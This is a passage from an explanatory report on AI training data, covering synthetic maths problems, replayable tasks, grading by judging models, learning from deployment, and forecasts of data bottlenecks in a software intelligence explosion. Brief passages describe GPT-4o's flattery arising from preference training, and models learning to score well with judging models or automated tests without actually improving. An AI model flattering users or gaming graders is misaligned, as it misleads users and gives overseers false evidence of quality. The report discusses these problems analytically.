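5. A teacher combines the new small problems into a larger one, following the way the original parts fitted together. It repeats this level by level until it has a complete new problem.
6. The model in training attempts the finished problem eight times. The method keeps the problem if between one and seven attempts succeed and at least one correct attempt ends within the token limit.

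In the divisor example, the two skills are finding prime factors and tracking remainders. A harder problem for the first skill might be to find the prime factors of the number of ways to choose 10 people from 20. A different problem for the second might use remainders after division by 4. The combined problem is to count the divisors of that number that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The solver needs the same two skills but has to find a new way to reach the answer, which is 8.

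Given about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had never solved, the method produced at least one usable new problem for 74.7% of them, compared with 43.8% for direct requests. The test with 64 problems used about 14.3 million tokens and produced 28 problems that met every criterion. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize used in its calculation, each of those would cost less than $8, while tasks written by people usually cost at least $200. The comparison is tilted in the method's favour because short maths problems need no environment, but the difference is very large.

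### What the new problems added

For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on several sets of problems and tested it on eight maths benchmarks, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer.

| Training set | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.2 | |
| Whole pool | 62.3 | 1.1 |
| Golden Goose | 63.1 | 1.9 |
| Direct variants | 66.8 | 5.6 |
| Informative problems from the pool | 67.0 | 5.8 |
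| MagicBeanStalk | 69.8 | 8.6 |

Selecting the right human problems produced two thirds of the best result, and the new problems added another 2.8 points. The sets differed in size, but MagicBeanStalk also did better in the earlier comparison, where the sets were about the same size. Golden Goose might have done better if the researchers had selected its tasks for this model.

Much of the gain came from learning to finish sooner. When the token limit was doubled from 16,000, the untrained model scored 75.9, higher than any trained model had scored at the original limit. At the doubled limit, MagicBeanStalk's advantage over the untrained model shrank to 1.5 points, and the model trained on selected human problems scored 3.9 points below the untrained one. Shorter reasoning saves compute on every answer, but that is different from being able to solve problems the model couldn't solve before.

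Results on a harder test suggest that the model learned more than to be brief. On 47 difficult competition problems, with the higher limit, the untrained model solved 16.2% and the MagicBeanStalk version solved 27.1%. The difference is about five problems, so it needs confirmation on a larger set. The model improved less on the original hard problems. After training, it solved 25.0% of the 1,250 at least once in eight attempts, but the untrained model solved 9.5% when it tried again, and the version trained on direct variants solved 23.2%.

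The same new problems also helped DeepSeek V4 Flash, which started with a higher score. Its average rose from 72.4 to 77.9, although the researchers had chosen the problems to suit gpt-oss-120b. This test used only one attempt per problem, so its result is less precise.

Some of the answers are probably wrong. Three leading models checked 150 of the new maths problems, and all three rejected the problem or its answer in 8.0% of them. At least two accepted 80.0%. The true error rate may well be between 8% and 20%, though the checkers can also be wrong about hard problems.

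The method also worked outside pure mathematics. It turned 340 expert questions about corporate credit agreements into more than 14,000 informative finance problems, about 42 per question. Training on them raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 32.4% to 39.3% on one finance test and from 65.9% to 68.3% on another.

### Models without a stronger teacher

The table compares what each method needs and the largest models that the researchers trained with it.

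| Method | Help from other models | Human material besides pre-training | Grader | Largest models trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | None | None | Python interpreter | 14 billion parameters |
| AlphaProof | A Gemini model translates problems | A million problems and a library of proofs | Lean | A specialised prover, 3 billion |
| Golden Goose | GPT-5 writes questions | Textbooks, forums and web pages | Removed text | 4 billion, later gpt-oss-120b |
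| Combined environments | None for combining | 300 existing environments | Existing functions | 14 billion |
| EnvFactory | Agents build environments and solve tasks | Documentation of real tools | Reference actions and database | 8 billion |
| Frontier Learning | None | Adjustable puzzle generators | The generator's checker | 7 billion |
| MagicBeanStalk | Five strong models | Problems with known answers | Generated answers | gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Flash |

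None of these experiments trained a general model at the 2026 frontier. The results for small models are especially hard to extend to frontier models because almost any reinforcement learning may bring out abilities the small models already have, as the experiment with a single maths problem suggested. The tests on gpt-oss-120b and the ProRL model are more informative because developers had already trained both heavily.

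MagicBeanStalk's teachers were clearly stronger than the model they were helping. The strongest solved 59 of the 98 hard problems in one attempt, while gpt-oss-120b had solved none in eight. Some of the model's gain may therefore come from the teachers' knowledge rather than the method. For a frontier developer, the important experiment would be to train a model with itself as the only teacher.

This could work. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 300 attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 95% of the time, and checking against the known answer identifies it. The model could then break that solution into parts itself. It also has an advantage when writing a new problem, because it starts with the parts and their solutions, while a solver gets only the finished question. AlphaProof's variants and Absolute Zero's puzzles suggest that a model can learn from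 tasks it generates.

However, both of those systems had software to verify the results. Without it, the model would have to check its own answers to problems it can barely solve. It would tend to miss its own mistakes, and training would then reward wrong answers. With five teachers, between 8% and 20% of MagicBeanStalk's answers were already in doubt.

It is also unclear how many rounds such a method can sustain. Lu and colleagues report results for one set of new problems but not for a second set made for the improved model. Each round needs problems that are hard for the current model but have a known answer, and only about 4,900 problems in a pool of 78,000 met both conditions for gpt-oss-120b. Fewer would qualify for a stronger model, and a larger share of them would be faulty. People may therefore have to keep writing the hardest problems, even if machines can turn each one into dozens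 more.

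## 2026: skills that are hard to simulate or grade, and forecasts of a shortage

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being able to restart a task from exactly the same point, as often as training requires, matters as much as being able to grade the result. A computer can do this with a Lean theorem, a Python puzzle or a booking on a simulated travel site, but nobody can do it with a lawsuit or a new business.

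### Why a task has to be replayable

Dwarkesh calls a task grindable if a model can attempt it many times in parallel in a simulator that always behaves the same way. For a programming task, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository and let each try to add the missing feature. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had similarly required in November 2025 that an environment be resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and able to give a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025).

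Dwarkesh's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites through the screen. Grading is easy, because an order on Etsy either went through or didn't. Yet models had improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding and maths. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them, and good copies of websites take people a lot of work to build. Dwarkesh accepts that there are other causes too, since models see less good visual material in pre-training and video quickly fills the context window, the amount of input a model can take in at once. The gap between coding and computer use therefore suggests that replayability matters, but doesn't show how much.

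The argument is stronger for work that can't be simulated, such as building a company, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. The results may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun events with one action changed to see whether it made the difference.

Suppose a particular opening argument raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, one would need

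(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

trials with the argument and another 1,560 without it. Trials in that number are routine for a program in a container, but no law firm has 3,120 cases that are alike in every other way. Training doesn't need this much certainty about any single action, because it averages small, noisy corrections over many tasks. But if each case comes up only once, the noise is much larger.

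Human lawyers learn from far fewer cases, so the argument depends on sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become good at something. Dwarkesh estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans, and Forethought notes that they learn from 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever processes. In a companion essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh says that models have improved mainly through more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much more efficient learners. If they became much more efficient, replaying the same task thousands of times would matter much less.

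### Computer use since June

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task. Some computer-use scores count only fully completed tasks, while others give partial credit. These two scores are comparable with each other, but not necessarily with scores from older versions of the test or from other developers.

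The shortfall from a perfect score shrank by a fifth, from 34.3 to 27.4 points. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models work in a text-based terminal that is easy to reset, it shrank by more than half between the same two models. Dwarkesh would expect this difference, but one pair of models and two tests of different difficulty can't establish a pattern.

Faster progress wouldn't refute him either, because he expects computer use to improve greatly once models can build accurate copies of websites on their own. EnvFactory's agents already build simple environments without human help. Better evidence against him would be a model that became much better at running a real business after training only on unrelated tasks.

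### Whether the learning carries over

According to Dwarkesh, the leading developers are betting roughly that millions of gradable tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model to work on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite mistakes and ambiguity. The model would then learn the details of a job as a new employee does, except that its first six months of experience would be stored in its context window.

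The most informative studies of transfer train the same starting model on different tasks. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. Absolute Zero's programming puzzles made a coding model much better at maths, and Xiang and colleagues' chains of small puzzles slightly improved performance on unrelated benchmarks. But Tan and colleagues found that training on maths had almost no effect on programming or science, and Cheng and colleagues found that its effect on other subjects differed between two models.

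Skills therefore do transfer, but unevenly, and the effect depends on the starting model. Code and maths may also be an unusually favourable pair, since both require careful step-by-step reasoning. The larger problem is that these studies used only short, easily graded tasks, so they didn't test whether such training helps with work that takes months and can't be restarted.

The sceptics have little direct evidence on that point. Dwarkesh cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on, but admits he may be reading too much into it. A model could have trouble with long inputs and still transfer its skills well. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that companies would have shown strong generalisation by now if they had it. But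 a convincing demonstration would mean disclosing what a model trained on, which companies prefer to keep secret. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that generalisation happens sometimes and is messy to track, and the public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim either way.

### Grading by judgment

If transfer is limited, developers have to train directly on more kinds of work. When a task has no answer key, they can have a model grade answers against a rubric or pick the better of two.

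DeepSeek trained R1 against a judging model in the last stage of its training, and R1's AlpacaEval score rose by more than 25 points. This shows that a model can learn to write answers that score well with judging models. It is weaker evidence that people would find the answers so much better, because AlpacaEval scores also come from a judging model.

Automatic tests have a similar weakness. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If eight rollouts all pass the tests but a maintainer would accept only four, all eight have an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing about writing code that maintainers want. A judging model that scored those four higher would restore the signal, but one that scored the other four higher would make the trained model worse.

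Even a perfect rubric can contain only what its writers know. Experts can grade a legal brief within an hour, whereas the court may take two years to decide the case. The rubric makes the task short and replayable, but the model learns what experts believe persuades a court. That may be enough to match good lawyers, but it gives the model no way to discover that the experts are wrong.

Models used as judges could also grade the intermediate steps of long tasks. Forethought expects this to produce much more training data per task, but only as a one-time increase.

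### Learning from deployment

Dwarkesh proposes that models learn from the work they do for users. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a leading developer's compute goes to serving models, which currently does almost nothing to improve them. Yet only deployment reveals what organisations need and what mistakes a model makes there. He doubts that longer context windows can replace changes to the weights, because a record that grows with every user would become unmanageable, and because compressing what they learn helps people to generalise.

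OpenAI's training on users' preferences was a simple version of this, and it contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. The feedback came from real users, but whether a user likes an answer is only loosely related to whether the answer is good. A stricter signal, such as whether a programmer has kept the model's code after a week, would be harder to improve through flattery, but it would take a week to collect.

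Deployment gives a developer one attempt at each of many different cases, rather than many attempts at the same one. With millions of users, that can be enough to train a model on short tasks with quick results. Longer tasks are harder because failure is expensive. A model with a 2% pass rate fails 49 times for every success, and clients won't pay for legal work that fails that often. A model would have to be fairly good before it could learn much from deployment.

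Customers may also refuse to let AI companies train on their data. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business by promising never to do this, since the resulting model could help a client's competitors. It expects exclusive arrangements to solve much of this problem. A model trained on a firm's records would work only for that firm, though learning would be slower than with pooled data.

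Companies may fail to pool their data even when all of them would gain. In Forethought's example, three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, total profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, total profits are $5, but the third company controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. Each company therefore does better by holding out while the other two sell. But those two would be left with $1 between them, down from $2, so they wouldn't sell either. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is, but it shows that high prices for data don't guarantee a supply.

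### One missing skill after another

Developers may not need a general solution. They can identify a valuable skill that models lack, build tasks for it, add them to the next training run, and then do the same for another skill. Each round would make the models more useful, and the added revenue would pay for the next. Models could also build a growing share of the tasks. On this view, models could automate a large part of the economy even if they still learn much less efficiently than people.

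A rough calculation suggests that money wouldn't prevent this. At $2,000 per task, Mercor's set of 1,800 tasks for GLM 4.7 would cost about $4.1 million, including the compute to train on them. A similar set for each of a thousand fields would bring the total to $4.1 billion. At ten hours per task, writing them all would take 18 million hours, a little under two years' work for Mercor's experts at their mid-2026 rate. After training on Mercor's tasks, the model still scored only 26.6% on corporate law, so each field might need many rounds. Ten rounds would cost $41 billion, about twice OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research and development compute.

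Those prices apply only to skills for which people can build a replayable task and a grader. Reed also doubts the pace, since an engineer at Mechanize spends about a week on each task. Reed finds it hard to believe that developers will reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) one patch at a time. This is a good objection to forecasts of sudden, general superhuman ability, but a weaker one to forecasts of gradual automation, which could proceed field by field over a decade.

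Interconnects forecasts that the cost of each further task will rise, but also that models will become about 95% reliable at many tasks they now complete 1 to 5% of the time. A pass rate of 1 to 5% is about the lowest at which RLVR gets enough successes to learn from.

### Forethought's forecast

If AI takes over AI research, models may find ways to learn from much less data, and the prices of today's tasks would matter little. Forethought's report of September 8, 2026 examines whether data shortages could prevent this. It divides the future into three phases. In the first, developers automate AI research by continuing to scale up training. In the second, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software very rapidly on a roughly constant stock of chips. In the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy. The table shows where Forethought expects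 shortages in the first two phases.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training | If RL transfers poorly, developers may need separate data for many parts of research |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant, because software progress means doing more with less data and compute | Harder to improve above the level of human experts | No human writing exists on techniques that AI invents |

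Forethought thinks delays in the first phase are plausible. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most kinds of research work.

Data quality becomes a problem in the second phase because the source of good data changes. Today developers can filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations, or ask a model to rebuild software that people wrote. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. In each case, people already have the knowledge or have built the product, and the developer only has to extract it. AI has to do the work itself to produce data better than the best experts can. A model might spend an hour designing an excellent experiment, train on the result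 until it can produce similar designs in a minute, and then spend another hour on something harder.

Training data can exceed the level of human experts, as AlphaProof's proofs show, and experts can also set problems that they can check but not solve. Forethought claims only that producing such data takes more effort. It adds that data in many areas is already close to expert level. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

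Forethought calls the coverage problem a paradigm tax. Models work well with the Transformer, the network design behind language models, because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be only a few papers on it, all written by AI. A system that learns inefficiently could match human researchers on the old design but fall behind them on the new one. It would have to write a large and varied collection of examples to catch up.

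The experiments with the programming language Q suggest that teaching a model an unfamiliar skill may take little data, since a bank of only 50 worked examples made RLVR far more effective in a language the model barely knew.

Forethought concludes that shortages will slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it more than twice as long. It then expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from for each job. But the recordings would not show any result that took longer than four months to arrive.

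### Slower at every stage, but still accelerating?

The conclusion depends on the argument that neither of the two shortages in the second phase gets worse from one step to the next, because human data is equally absent at each. If the first step would have taken four months and the next one month, a slowdown that adds 50% to each makes them six months and one and a half months, so the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

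The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the slowdown stays the same. Let T_n be the time that step n would take without a shortage, and m_n the factor by which the shortage lengthens it. Progress keeps accelerating as long as

m_(n+1) / m_n < T_n / T_(n+1).

In Forethought's example, the right-hand side is 4. The slowdown would have to rise from a factor of 1.5 to more than 6 before the second step took longer than the first, so the conclusion holds despite a large error. If the two steps would have taken ten and eight months, the right-hand side is 1.25, and a rise from 1.5 to 1.9 is enough to stop the acceleration. The argument is therefore strongest for those who already expected a very fast explosion.

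The factor could rise. Even if human data is equally absent at every step, replacing it may not take the same amount of compute each time. If better data takes more and more reasoning to produce, and the stock of chips stays constant, producing data will use a growing share of the compute. Forethought also considers the opposite possibility, that data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human level and then stops getting harder. Progress would speed up more than expected after that point. Forethought thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely, but nobody has measured any of these patterns.

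A fixed wait is more damaging than a proportional slowdown. The table compares a 50% slowdown with a three-month wait per step for results from the outside world, assuming that each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before.

| Step | No shortage (months) | 50% slower | Three-month wait added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
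| Total | 7.5 | 11.25 | 19.5 |

Any number of further steps would fit into 12 months if the slowdown were proportional, but with the fixed wait no step can take less than three months, so the acceleration fades. Whether Forethought is right therefore depends on how much AI research has to wait for anything outside the data centre.

Forethought thinks a data shortage would do very little to slow the training of models for AI research, because AI companies have full access to where that research happens. They can see where a model fails, have other models write demonstrations, and build tasks to fix the problem. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed replies that research consists of many skills that take real experience to learn, such as judging experiments and running enormous computing clusters. Forethought's argument is stronger for small experiments,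 which a company can repeat thousands of times, but Reed's is stronger for decisions about the largest training runs, because a developer does only a few of those a year and can't repeat them cheaply.

A reader who commented on Forethought's report objects that research taste may require sample-efficient learning, because researchers have to keep updating it as the field moves. If so, progress might not be able to accelerate without more compute until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought expects the speed and number of AI systems to make up for this weakness at first, which is possible but untested.

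Reed's most fundamental objection is that better learning can't help without data to learn from. For most jobs, he argues, the internet contains commentary on the work but no record of people doing it. Training a model on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Some of the missing data doesn't exist anywhere, because it depends on how customers, voters or competitors will react to something new, which only deployment can reveal.

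Reed's distinction is useful, but he overstates it by treating the relevant data as zero. Descriptions of a task can raise a model's pass rate above zero, which is enough for RLVR to begin if the task can be replayed. Forethought also answers that developers need a good learning method rather than a model that already knows every job. Its example is AlphaZero, a method that learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. But both games have exact rules and allow unlimited replays, so the example shows only that a method can work across replayable problems. It doesn't show that the method would work for a business that gets one attempt, and testing methods on a wide range of digital tasks would provide only indirect evidence of that.

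A shortage of compute may prevent a software intelligence explosion before a shortage of data does. Some software improvements work only in larger training runs, and Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block an explosion, though it classes this as a compute problem. The usual measure of whether progress will accelerate is r, the return on research effort, which is above 1 if doubling the total effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives one rough estimate in which compute limits cut the effective return about threefold, to below 1. It also proposes experiments to isolate how much of the past gain in software came from data, which would help test Forethought's claims.

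### The aggregate record

Overall progress shows no sign of a data wall so far. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Its earlier analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before.

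The best score has risen at a steady rate, whereas it should have started to flatten if post-training tasks had begun to run out. It rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. But Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the second rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 points a year, and a mild slowdown is still possible.

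The index can't show how much of this came from post-training data. Epoch AI divides gains between training compute and software, which includes both better data and better algorithms. It estimated that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, but it didn't separate the effects of data and algorithms. A steady rate also doesn't prove that every input is plentiful. Forethought thinks that limited internet text held back progress in 2025 and that reinforcement learning made up for it. Developers could similarly be making up for a shortage of tasks by spending more money per task, using more compute or having models reason for longer.

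DeepSeek's models allow a rough comparison, because R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 share a base model. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. Post-training with about 80,000 automatically graded questions therefore added 6.6 points, equal to nearly half a year of progress at the frontier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those questions, since R1 also trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations and writes much longer answers. Leading developers haven't published the figures needed to repeat the comparison for newer models.

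The index is also a poor test of Dwarkesh's argument because it consists of benchmarks, which need tasks that people can give to many models under the same conditions and then grade. He expects the skills that can't be tested this way to lag.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump in one Anthropic model, Mythos. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training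 compute, and thought most of it came from using AI in research.

This is compatible with Epoch's steady line. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. Part of that faster growth was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 when it came out. METR also counted unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate.

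METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible limits had changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't see what METR learned about the company's supply of training data.
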